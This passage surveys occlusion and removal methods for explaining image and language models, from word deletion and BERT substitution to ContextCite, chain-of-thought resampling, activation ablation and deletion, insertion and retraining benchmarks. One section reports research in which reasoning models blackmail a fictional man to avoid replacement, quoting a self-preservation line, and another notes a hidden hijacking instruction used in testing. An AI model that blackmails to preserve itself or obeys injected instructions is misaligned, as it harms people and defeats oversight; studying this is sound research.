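where $b_0$ is the reference value. The constant $b$ cancels. Subtracting 1.5 from "healthy" can change a masked scan's prediction back to "tumour", but it leaves every attribution on this scale as it was. If $W$ only rescales each class, the ranking of the regions also stays the same. The ranking can change only if $W$ mixes the classes, and the score for "tumour" then includes some of the original effects on other classes.

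If the program uses separate corrections for different amounts of masking, part of the measured drop comes from switching corrections between the complete scan and the masked one. This adds the same amount to every score when the regions are of equal size. On the probability scale, even a constant addition can change the ranking, because the same change in the softmax inputs has different effects at different probabilities.

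So a correction that only shifts the class scores preserves the original model's attributions, including any error caused by a black patch having stronger edges in some places than in others. A correction that mixes the classes may reduce such errors, but the resulting attributions describe the network and the correction together. Even this option requires the class scores for both complete and masked inputs, which some commercial language models do not provide.

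## Leaving out words, sentences and internal activations in language models

A language model accepts sentences of different lengths, so a program can delete a word and close the gap without needing a grey square or an infiller to fill it. But the deletion usually changes more than the word. Deleting "film" from "The film was not good" leaves "The was not good", which is ungrammatical, while deleting "not" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. In both cases the later words move up one place, so a model that encodes positions processes "good" as the fourth word instead of the fifth.

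Deleting "not" is the more awkward case. No replacement value is inserted, but "was" and "good" are now adjacent, and "was good" contradicts the original. Deleting a word can therefore introduce evidence, just as green paint can.

### One "not", several scores

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.95 probability of being a negative review. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A language model given the sentence without "not" fills the gap with "very" 40% of the time, "quite" 30% and "not" itself 30%. The classifier gives the resulting sentences probabilities of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.95, and their weighted average is 0.32.

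| What happens to "not" | What the classifier reads | Probability of "negative" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was good" | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Mask token | "The film was", a hidden word, "good" | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Likely substitutes | "The film was very/quite/not good" | 0.32 on average | 0.63 |

Deleting "not" compares the review with one that praises the film. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the word changes the verdict, but a reader who couldn't make out the word would not conclude that the film was good. The mask token is closer to that reader's situation, provided that the classifier was trained to treat it as a hidden word. Substituting words from a language model compares the review with what people usually write in that position. The substitutes sometimes include "not" itself, so the score is lower than it would be if "not" were excluded.

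The score for "good" in "The film was not good" also depends on the comparison. Deleting "good" leaves the fragment "The film was not". A language model might instead replace it with "bad", and since "The film was not bad" is mild praise, "good" can receive a positive score for the class "negative".

### Erasing words from film reviews

An early and widely copied version of occlusion for text comes from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erase a word, measure the relative change in the classifier's loss for the correct label, and average over the test sentences that contain the word:

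$$I(w) = \frac{S(x_{\setminus w}) - S(x)}{S(x)}, \qquad S(x) = -\ln p(\text{correct label} \mid x)$$

The paper prints the two terms of the numerator the other way round, but its results only fit this version.

Li and colleagues compared three recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a summary forward. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in a network that reads in both directions, 32 in a similar one that reads only forwards, and 3.3 in a simpler design. They conclude that the first network is the most sensitive to sentiment words. But the measure exaggerates such differences. Erasing a word scores about 103 if it lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, but only 9 if the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to the same level. Part of the gap between the networks may therefore reflect how confident they were before the word was erased.

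Negative scores were useful for finding mistakes. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scores −0.82, so erasing it removes 82% of the loss. The network had apparently treated the word as criticism of the film. Erasing "best" has a similar effect in a negative review that calls "lowering your expectations" the best way to enjoy the film.

They also looked for the fewest words whose removal changes a classification, the text equivalent of the smallest destroying region. A second model learned to choose these words in hotel reviews. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of erased words if the predicted rating changed, and zero otherwise. The selected phrases often concerned the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the service. But the reward depends only on whether the rating changes, so it doesn't show whether a phrase supported the rating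 or whether deleting it made the rest of the review misleading.

### A question reduced to "did"

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest importance as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

In one example, the model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When the program cut the question down to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged about two words.

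People did much worse with these remnants. Their score on the reading questions fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one, and their accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 76% to 41%. In the third task, judging how two sentences relate, people did almost as well with the remnant (53%) as with the full sentence (55%) on pairs labelled "neutral", so "nonsensical to humans" is too strong for that class.

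The program never shortened the paragraph or the picture. A model that can guess the most likely answer from the paragraph alone doesn't need the question, so the example of "did" may reveal a real shortcut as well as a strange reaction to a fragment. The search is also biased towards strange reactions, because it tries many deletions and keeps those that leave the answer unchanged, much as optimising a mask can produce one that relies on any pattern that works.

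Word scores were unstable as the program deleted words. In a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important after the program deleted a single unimportant word. A heat map for the full question does not show this instability.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. They trained the models further to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when given a remnant. Accuracy on complete inputs stayed about the same, and the average reduced reading question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The other two tasks improved less. This training target is nearly the opposite of the one in Counterfactual Training, which keeps the original label on a shortened text. An even spread is the better target when a remnant contains no usable evidence, but a remnant such as "wonderful" is still evidence of a positive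 review.

### Averaging over a language model's substitutes

In 2020, two groups independently replaced words with substitutes from a language model. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describe a classifier that has learned to label ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but it labels "It's a ." as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then lower the score, and deleting words from a negative review would change nothing. The attributions would reflect how the classifier responds to ungrammatical text rather than how it classifies intact reviews.

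Their method, OLM, is conditional replacement with the language model BERT as the infiller:

$$a_i = f_c(x) - \sum_{w} p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; f_c(x_{i \leftarrow w})$$

BERT takes the sentence without word $i$ as input and gives each candidate $w$ a probability. In practice, the program draws 100 words for each position and averages the classifier's outputs.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) use the same average but compare log-odds, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for pixels. They weight the candidate replacements by probability instead of drawing them at random. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and running the classifier with each of them in place of every word would be slow. Skipping candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000 left 791 on average and hardly changed the scores.

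In their opening example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills up short texts, lowers the probability to 0.890. The odds fall from about 47 to 8, which gives the comma a score of 2.5 in base-2 log-odds. When BERT supplies the replacements instead, unlikely words have little effect on the score. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002.

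Kim and colleagues report that their method, which draws replacement words from BERT, gives an average score of 0.053 to words that human annotators had marked as neutral, compared with 0.175 when a zero replaces the word. They also replaced the highest-ranked words step by step and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.497, an unknown-word token 0.517 and zero 0.528. These differences are small, and the test probably favours their method because both draw replacements from BERT.

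How much OLM's scores differ from those of simple deletion depends on the task. Harbecke and Alt found an average correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of scores for judging how sentences relate, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging grammar. The choice of replacement clearly matters, but a low correlation can't show which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt don't claim that it does.

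### When "glum" counts in favour of a film

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) uses the review "good film, but very glum." as an example. The classifier gives it a 0.98 probability of being positive. Deleting "good" removes nearly all of that probability, so deletion attributes the prediction almost entirely to that word. With OLM, which replaces words with ones BERT proposes, the highest score in the sentence is 0.57, partly because BERT often proposes "good" again or a similar word such as "great".

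OLM also counts "glum" as evidence for a positive review. In 26 of 100 draws, BERT replaced it with "bad", and "good film, but very bad" has a positive probability of 0.003. Those draws alone add about 0.25 to the score of "glum". The score is correct as a comparison with what people tend to write after "good film, but very", since "glum" is less negative than expected. A positive score in the heat map therefore doesn't mean that the word itself is positive.

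Changing the language model can also change the scores, even if the classifier stays the same. With ordinary BERT, Kim and colleagues got scores of 0.256 for "film" and 0.631 for "movie" in two positive reviews. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. They regard this as an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion. They may be right, but a language model trained on film reviews will also restore these words more often, which could hide a classifier's real dependence on them, as with the snow in the husky example.

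Grammar judgments are the hardest case for this approach, because a language model's substitutions tend to correct ungrammatical sentences. In "The person confessed responsible", the model replaces "confessed" with "was", which changes the classifier's label to "acceptable". In a correct sentence, the substitutes usually fit, so the label stays the same. Among sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence, Harbecke found that the average word scored 0.275 in the 165 unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in the 678 acceptable ones. Deletion tends to favour acceptable sentences with higher scores instead, because removing a word easily makes a correct sentence ungrammatical.

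Both methods usually replace one word with one other word. This can't measure the effect of a construction such as "good ... but ... glum", where the remaining words largely determine what fits the gap. Kim and colleagues' formula extends to several words at once, but it then requires many more combinations and depends more on the language model.

### Which passage led to the answer?

Generative models often answer from documents in their prompt, which researchers call the context. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures which sentences of the context caused a given answer. A sentence can cause an answer without supporting it, for example when the model misreads the sentence and states something false.

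ContextCite keeps the answer fixed. It removes a random selection of sentences from the context, on average half of them, and records the probability $f(v)$ that the model would write the same answer again. After a number of such runs, it fits a linear model on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution. The method is close to LIME, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The penalty works because usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs and could have missed a fact that two sentences both state.

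Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries, using two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and using the model's attention weights. The main measure was how much less likely the answer became without the highest-ranked sentences. In another test, they hid an instruction in the context to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

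These results are useful for predicting what happens when sentences are missing. But the test removes sentences in the same way as the method, so it can't show whether removal is the right comparison. Removing a whole sentence leaves the grammar of the others intact, but "It opened in 1889" loses its meaning if the sentence removed before it named the Eiffel Tower. The sentence with the name would then get credit for a date it doesn't contain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe removal as a design choice and mention a placeholder as an alternative.

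When ContextCite attributes the second sentence of an answer, it keeps the first sentence in place. If the first sentence names the city, the model can repeat the name even when the source is gone. The source then gets a low score for the second sentence, although the name originally came from that source.

### Measuring a step of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each sentence becomes input for the next. Deleting one sentence and keeping the rest is therefore a weak test of that sentence's influence. If a model writes "That makes 20 bits" and then "20 bits seems too many", deleting the first sentence leaves the number in the second.

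In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared two ways around this problem. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one reasoning chain that led to the correct answer and one that didn't. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

The older way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model after that sentence, force it to answer immediately, and compare the answers with those it gives when stopped one sentence earlier. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation may only carry out a plan that the model chose much earlier, and the plan scores low because a model forced to answer right after it hasn't yet done the calculation.

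In the other method, the model rewrites everything from the chosen sentence onwards, 100 times. Call the original sentence $S_i$ and the new sentence in its place $T_i$. The importance of $S_i$ is the divergence between the final answers in the two conditions:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

$A$ is the final answer when $S_i$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes a different sentence in its place. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original. If only two answers occur, and 80% of continuations reach one of them with the original sentence but 50% reach it with a different sentence, the importance is 0.22.

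Planning and backtracking sentences ("Wait...") matter more than calculation by this measure. The two results need not conflict, because one method measures what a sentence adds to an immediate answer and the other measures how it changes the rest of the chain.

Bogdan and colleagues also used a method closer to omission. They left the sentence in the text but blocked all later tokens from attending to it, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. They acknowledge that blocking attention could produce unfamiliar internal states, so they checked the results against resampling. The two sets of scores agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention targets direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones, but the correlation is still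 too weak to use either method to validate the other.

### The model puts the sentence back

Resampling is a form of conditional replacement in which the model under study generates the replacement text itself. The replacement therefore can't introduce evidence from a second model, but the model may write the removed idea again a few lines later.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, turned this into a measurement. They call the number of times that the program has to intervene before an idea stays away its resilience. They then compute importance from only those continuations in which the idea never returns:

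$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \geq i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

They applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. They used 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some of these chains contained sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take as the model's motive for the blackmail.

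The self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four interventions, fewer than for any other kind. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points when two outcomes are equally likely. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had hidden this difference, making all kinds of sentence look about equally important, because the model could restore an idea after it was removed.

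Macar and colleagues infer that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisation, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that writing them hardly affects the decision. The scenario could still make the model act to preserve itself even if no sentence mentions self-preservation. Plans also score high partly because of how importance is measured, since a chain in which no sentence proposes a threatening email is unlikely to end with one.

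### Does edited text behave like the model's own?

Many earlier experiments inserted handwritten sentences into a chain of thought. Macar and colleagues compared these insertions with text that the model writes itself. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different run. They produced a fourth kind by letting the model continue from the insertion point many times and picking continuations that expressed the desired idea.

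The table shows how the text continued immediately after the insertion. In the remaining cases, which the table leaves out, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing the plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
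| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Models ignored foreign sentences at least about twice as often as resampled ones. The two kinds of sentence had much more similar immediate effects on plans, especially for blackmail, but their effects on final decisions differed greatly. Foreign sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, whereas resampled ones changed them substantially and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the models often responded to a foreign sentence at first and then returned to their earlier course.

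Sentences that the same model wrote in a different run did no better than handwritten ones, so a sentence from the model must also fit the chain at that point. But a sentence that fits is probably also more specific, and "Exposing Kyle could backfire" is a better argument than a general remark about ethics. The comparison therefore shows that handwritten edits can badly understate the effect of an idea, but not whether this is due to unfamiliar wording or weaker content.

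Deleting part of a prompt can fail in a related way. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the chain and let the model continue. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, with the rate usually rising gradually. The hint had already shaped the reasoning, so someone who deleted only the hint and kept the finished chain would greatly underestimate its effect.

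### Replacing activations inside the network

Researchers also leave out parts of the network itself. An activation is a number that a unit inside the network computes for a given input. To ablate an activation, researchers replace it with another number and record what happens to the output. The next layer needs a number as input, so the activation can't be truly omitted either.

The simplest replacement value is zero. Li and colleagues set hidden units to zero, and did the same with dimensions of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. With one popular set of vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another became dominant. Both dimensions were related to how common a word is, and removing both before retraining did not lower performance. The trained network had therefore relied on numbers that the task didn't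 require, like the credit model with its dollar and euro columns.

Zero is a poor replacement for the output of a unit that is always near 5, because the next layer has never received a value like that. The unit's mean over many inputs is usually closer to its normal output. But if the unit only ever outputs 4 or 6, the next layer has never received the mean of 5 either. Resampling takes the value from another input, so the value is realistic but may add information from that input. In a sentence about the capital of France, an activation from a sentence about Italy could push the model towards "Rome".

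Li and Janson call this misleading effect spoofing, and their optimal ablation is an attempt to keep it as small as possible. It replaces activation $A$ with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\,L\bigl(f(x;\, A \leftarrow a),\, y\bigr)\bigr]$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so every constant removes the same information. Any extra loss from a worse constant therefore comes from the value inserted. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Independent resampling can't either, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses from such constants.

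Suppose a network's average loss is 0.30 when it is intact, 0.90 when one unit's activation is replaced with zero, and 0.32 when that activation is replaced with the best constant. Zero ablation would make the unit look very important because it raises the loss by 0.60, but 0.58 of that increase comes from the choice of zero. The remaining 0.02 is an estimate of the effect of losing the unit's information. It is only an estimate because even the best constant may disrupt the network's computation somewhat, or happen to correct an unrelated weakness.

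This is the same division into evidence lost and evidence introduced as for a covered patch, and here it can be estimated in practice because the loss is an average over many inputs. The occlusion score of one word in one sentence has no such average to minimise, and a replacement that is harmless across a whole dataset can still mislead the model in that sentence.

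## Whether tests can show which replacement is right

Researchers usually judge the replacement values for a single prediction indirectly. They compute attributions with each value and check which attributions best predict how the model's output changes when parts of the input are removed. The most common checks are the deletion and insertion tests, which also need replacement values for the missing parts.

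### Deletion and insertion step by step

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked part of the input and records the output. It then replaces the next part as well, and continues until nothing of the original is left. A good ranking should make the output fall early. An insertion test starts with an input that consists only of replacement values and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise early. If an attribution ranks the parts $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the scores are

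$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(x \text{ with } u_1, \dots, u_i \text{ replaced}\bigr)$$

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(x \text{ with only } u_1, \dots, u_i \text{ kept}\bigr)$$

A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good.

Take a model that adds up the brightness of three patches with different weights, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

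$$f = 4A + 2B + C, \qquad A = 0.6, \quad B = 1, \quad C = 0.6$$

The model's output for the intact picture is 5.0. Occlusion with black gives the patches scores of 2.4, 2.0 and 0.6, so A ranks first. Occlusion with mid-grey (0.5) gives them scores of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.1, so B ranks first. The deletion test can compare the two rankings.

| Ranking | Replacement in the test | One patch replaced | Two | Three | Deletion score |
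|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (from black) | Black | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.07 |
| B, A, C (from grey) | Black | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 |
| A, B, C (from black) | Grey | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.90 |
| B, A, C (from grey) | Grey | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.70 |

Whether the test uses black or grey, the ranking made with that value scores better. The insertion scores follow the same pattern, at 3.93 for the black ranking and 3.80 for the grey ranking when the test uses black, and 4.60 and 4.80 when it uses grey. Both rankings are exactly right for their own reference value, so the test has only detected which one was made with the replacement it uses. The same match may have helped the GAN fill in Chang and colleagues' comparison and blur in Sturmfels and colleagues'.

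### Different references, different winners

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard and colleagues prove that the best attribution method for a linear model depends on the reference used in the test. With zero as the reference, removing pixels in order of weight times brightness gives the lowest deletion score. Occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero reference both produce this order, as does RISE, which shows the model many randomly masked copies of a picture and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible.

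Their other case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each selected pixel. The result then depends on the pixel's weight but not its brightness. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods here are saliency, which uses the gradient of the output, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

The printed proof seems to have the order backwards. The noise is never negative, so it raises the output by half the pixel's weight on average, and the deletion score is lowest when the pixels with the smallest weights are replaced first. In the three-patch example, replacing A first gives average outputs of 7.0, 8.0 and 8.5, whereas replacing C first gives 5.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The gradient's order, which starts with A, is therefore the worst one. The main point still holds, because an order that depends on the weights alone will usually differ from one that depends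 on weight times brightness.

Adding noise is also an odd form of removal, since the original brightness is still there underneath.

The experiments used a ResNet-50, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The 11 references were zero, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the picture, a median colour, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the wave patterns that make up a picture. The deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the reference, so someone promoting a particular method could look for a reference that puts it near the top.

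On the ResNet, the insertion ranking was much more stable than the deletion ranking. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was as unstable as on the ResNet, and the insertion ranking changed more than it did on the ResNet.

### Why a steady ranking can still be wrong

To explain the difference, Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each edited picture was to the network, using its distance from the nearest training picture in the network's internal features. By this measure, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution pictures, while most of the deletion score came from in-distribution ones.

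The shapes of the two curves help explain this. When a ranking is good, the output in an insertion test rises after a few pixels are inserted, so most of the area under the curve builds up while the picture is still mostly replacement values. In a deletion test, the output starts high and then collapses, so most of the area builds up while the picture is nearly intact.

Picard and colleagues infer that insertion mainly rewards attributions that quickly make the picture resemble the network's training images. That would make the ranking stable but not necessarily faithful. This is plausible, but they don't test it separately, for example by checking whether the ranking changes for a network trained on images containing the replacement.

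They also tested whether the references were neutral, as one can with an all-grey picture, by running the ResNet on pictures made only of a reference. The network classified most of these pictures with high confidence. With such a reference, an insertion test starts from a picture that already contains evidence for some class, and a deletion test ends with one.

### A reference optimised for each network

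Picard and colleagues want a reference to remove information while keeping the picture familiar to the network. They measure removal by how far the class scores shrink as the reference replaces more of the picture, and familiarity by the distance to the nearest training picture. Among the ordinary references, they found that those that removed more information also made the picture less familiar.

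The two measures may not be independent. A class score can fall because the evidence is gone or because the network responds weakly to an unusual image. Some of the drop counted as removed information could therefore be an effect of the replacement.

Their proposed reference should depend on the network, because a picture that looks empty to a person may not be empty for the network. It should not depend on the picture being explained, since an infiller can put back the husky's snow. They look for a picture that produces no activity in the layer just before the class scores:

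$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase. The phase sets where the wave's crests lie. The strengths $r$ stay fixed at their averages over the dataset, and the optimiser adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. If the search succeeds completely, the last layer receives only zeros, and the class scores equal that layer's built-in constants.

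This reference gave a better compromise between the two measures than the ordinary ones. It also has several limits:

- The optimisation can stop at a poor solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- Nine models produced very different pictures, and no single picture can be empty for all models. A comparison between two models would therefore involve two references.
- The whole picture produces no activity, but the test inserts pieces of it next to pieces of a photograph. Nothing in the optimisation makes those mixtures neutral.

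A good compromise on these measures also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. Someone who chooses a reference for its low activity has decided what "no information" should mean. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show which attribution is faithful.

### Removing from both ends

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, try to steady the rankings without settling on one reference. They combine deletion with a test that removes the least important parts first. That test produces the same pictures as insertion, in reverse order, so their combined score is

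$$\text{SRG} = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}$$

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) combines the deletion and insertion tests because each has a limited range that depends on the replacement. Suppose that removing patches in random order gives an average probability of 0.2 with a disruptive replacement and 0.7 with a gentle one. With the disruptive replacement, a perfect ranking can improve on random order by at most 0.2 in deletion and 0.8 in insertion. With the gentle one, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The two limits always add up to 1, so the combined score has the same range whatever the replacement.

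Blücher and colleagues tried 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet pictures, combining five replacements, four patch sizes and two ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. The replacements were the average colour, another training picture, a colour from the same picture, a simple program that continues the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model. In each set-up, they ranked five attribution methods and a random order. Across the set-ups, deletion gave 17 different rankings, removing the least important parts first gave 23, and the combined score gave only 7. Those 7 differed mostly by swaps between neighbours or among the weaker methods.

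This improves consistency but doesn't remove the circularity. In the three-patch example, the ranking made with black still has the better combined score when the test uses black (2.87 against 2.60), and the ranking made with grey still has the better score when the test uses grey (1.10 against 0.70).

The consistency also has limits in practice. Picard and colleagues computed the combined score for 12 attribution methods and 10 references and found that the ranking of methods still changed with the reference, about as much as it did in the separate tests. They think Blücher and colleagues had left out references that remove information thoroughly. The number of methods may also have played a part, since twelve methods can be ranked in far more ways than five.

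### How large is the advantage of matching?

Blücher and colleagues are unusual in measuring the circularity. They divided pictures into 25 patches, computed Shapley values with several replacements, and scored each set of values in tests that used the same replacement or a different one. The values computed with the test's own replacement scored best in six of eight comparisons and lost by a tiny margin in the other two.

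In the test that continued the surrounding pixels into the gap, Shapley values with the matching replacement had a combined score of 0.47. The worst replacement, the average colour, scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, was the best method that didn't use occlusion and scored 0.35. Removing one patch at a time with the matching replacement scored 0.33.

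Blücher and colleagues take this as reassurance that the replacement doesn't dominate the benchmark, because even mismatched Shapley values stayed ahead. That is fair for this comparison, but the match made a difference of 0.07, more than the 0.05 by which the mismatched Shapley values led, so a match could easily decide a comparison between close competitors. The Shapley values also keep an advantage when the colour changes, because they come from replacing groups of the same 25 patches that the test replaces, whereas the competing methods score pixels and then average over each patch.

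In the same study, Blücher and colleagues also compared diffusion with omission on a vision transformer. The network's confidence in the original class fell in almost the same way whether they dropped tokens or filled the gaps with a diffusion model, and the internal features of the remaining tokens were similar too. They count this in favour of diffusion, which seems right for the randomly chosen patches they used. It may not hold when removing patches by rank takes out all of one cue, such as the snow around a husky, because a diffusion model can repaint the snow and dropping tokens does not.

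### Retraining after removal

An attribution test can also avoid unfamiliar inputs by training a new network on the edited inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues (2018) call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute attributions for all the training and test pictures and replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each. They then train a network on the edited training pictures and measure its accuracy on the edited test pictures. They repeat the procedure five times for each attribution method and share of pixels. They judge an attribution method to be better if it leads to a larger fall in accuracy.

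The new network was trained on images containing the replacement, so unfamiliar grey patches can no longer explain a fall in accuracy. The test isolates class information that the removed pixels carried and the remaining picture lacks. On artificial data where Sara Hooker and colleagues knew which features were informative, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the test began to remove the informative ones.

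However, this information is a property of the data, and the original network may not have used all of it. For the credit model that uses only its dollar column, a correct attribution ranks that column first. A model retrained without that column uses the euro column instead and predicts just as well, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible result. Sara Hooker and colleagues note that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to generate references for attributions, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

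Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case in which an attribution scores better on ROAR after losing all its information about the model. In a simplified version, the correct answer always equals input $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a coin toss. One model uses $x_1$, and another, useless model uses $x_2$. The correct attributions are therefore $x_1$ for the first model and $x_2$ for the second. When ROAR removes $x_2$ for the second model, the retrained model is perfect because $x_1$ is still there. An attribution that picks $x_1$ regardless of the model reduces accuracy to chance in both cases, so ROAR scores it higher than the correct attributions.

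### Pixels that count against the class

In ROAR tests, many popular attribution methods surprisingly do no better than random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this result to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the picture, and these can reveal a lot about the class.

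For example, suppose a hooked beak raises the class score for "kite" by 1 and the score for "eagle" by 2. With softmax, the probability of "kite" falls, so the beak gets a negative attribution for "kite" even though it raised that class's score. The beak therefore stays visible after ROAR removes the positive pixels, and a retrained network can use it to rule out nearly everything except birds of prey.

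Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest before retraining, so that high accuracy counts in favor of the ranking. To save computation, they also tried adjusting only the last layer of the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves the layers that detect features unchanged.

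Cai and colleagues compared three gradient-based methods on three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels, all three did worse than a random ranking. When the test kept those pixels instead, integrated gradients always came first, as they had expected from theory.

They expected it because integrated gradients uses an explicit reference value, but their test removes pixels by setting them to that same value. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well with a ResNet-50 but barely better than random with Swin, a type of transformer. They looked for the fault in integrated gradients this time, though they had blamed the test for the ROAR results. Either diagnosis may be right, but agreement with theory can't establish both.

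### Block-shaped gaps and telltale outlines

The shape of the removed area affects the results of retraining tests even when the ranking contains no information about the network. Song and colleagues removed half the area of pictures from a dataset of 200 bird species and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. A network can largely make up for scattered gaps using neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle may cover a bird's whole head.

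They then blurred the heat maps of several attribution methods, which makes the gaps more block-like. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A similar operation, which spreads the highest scores to their neighbours, improved it in 74.

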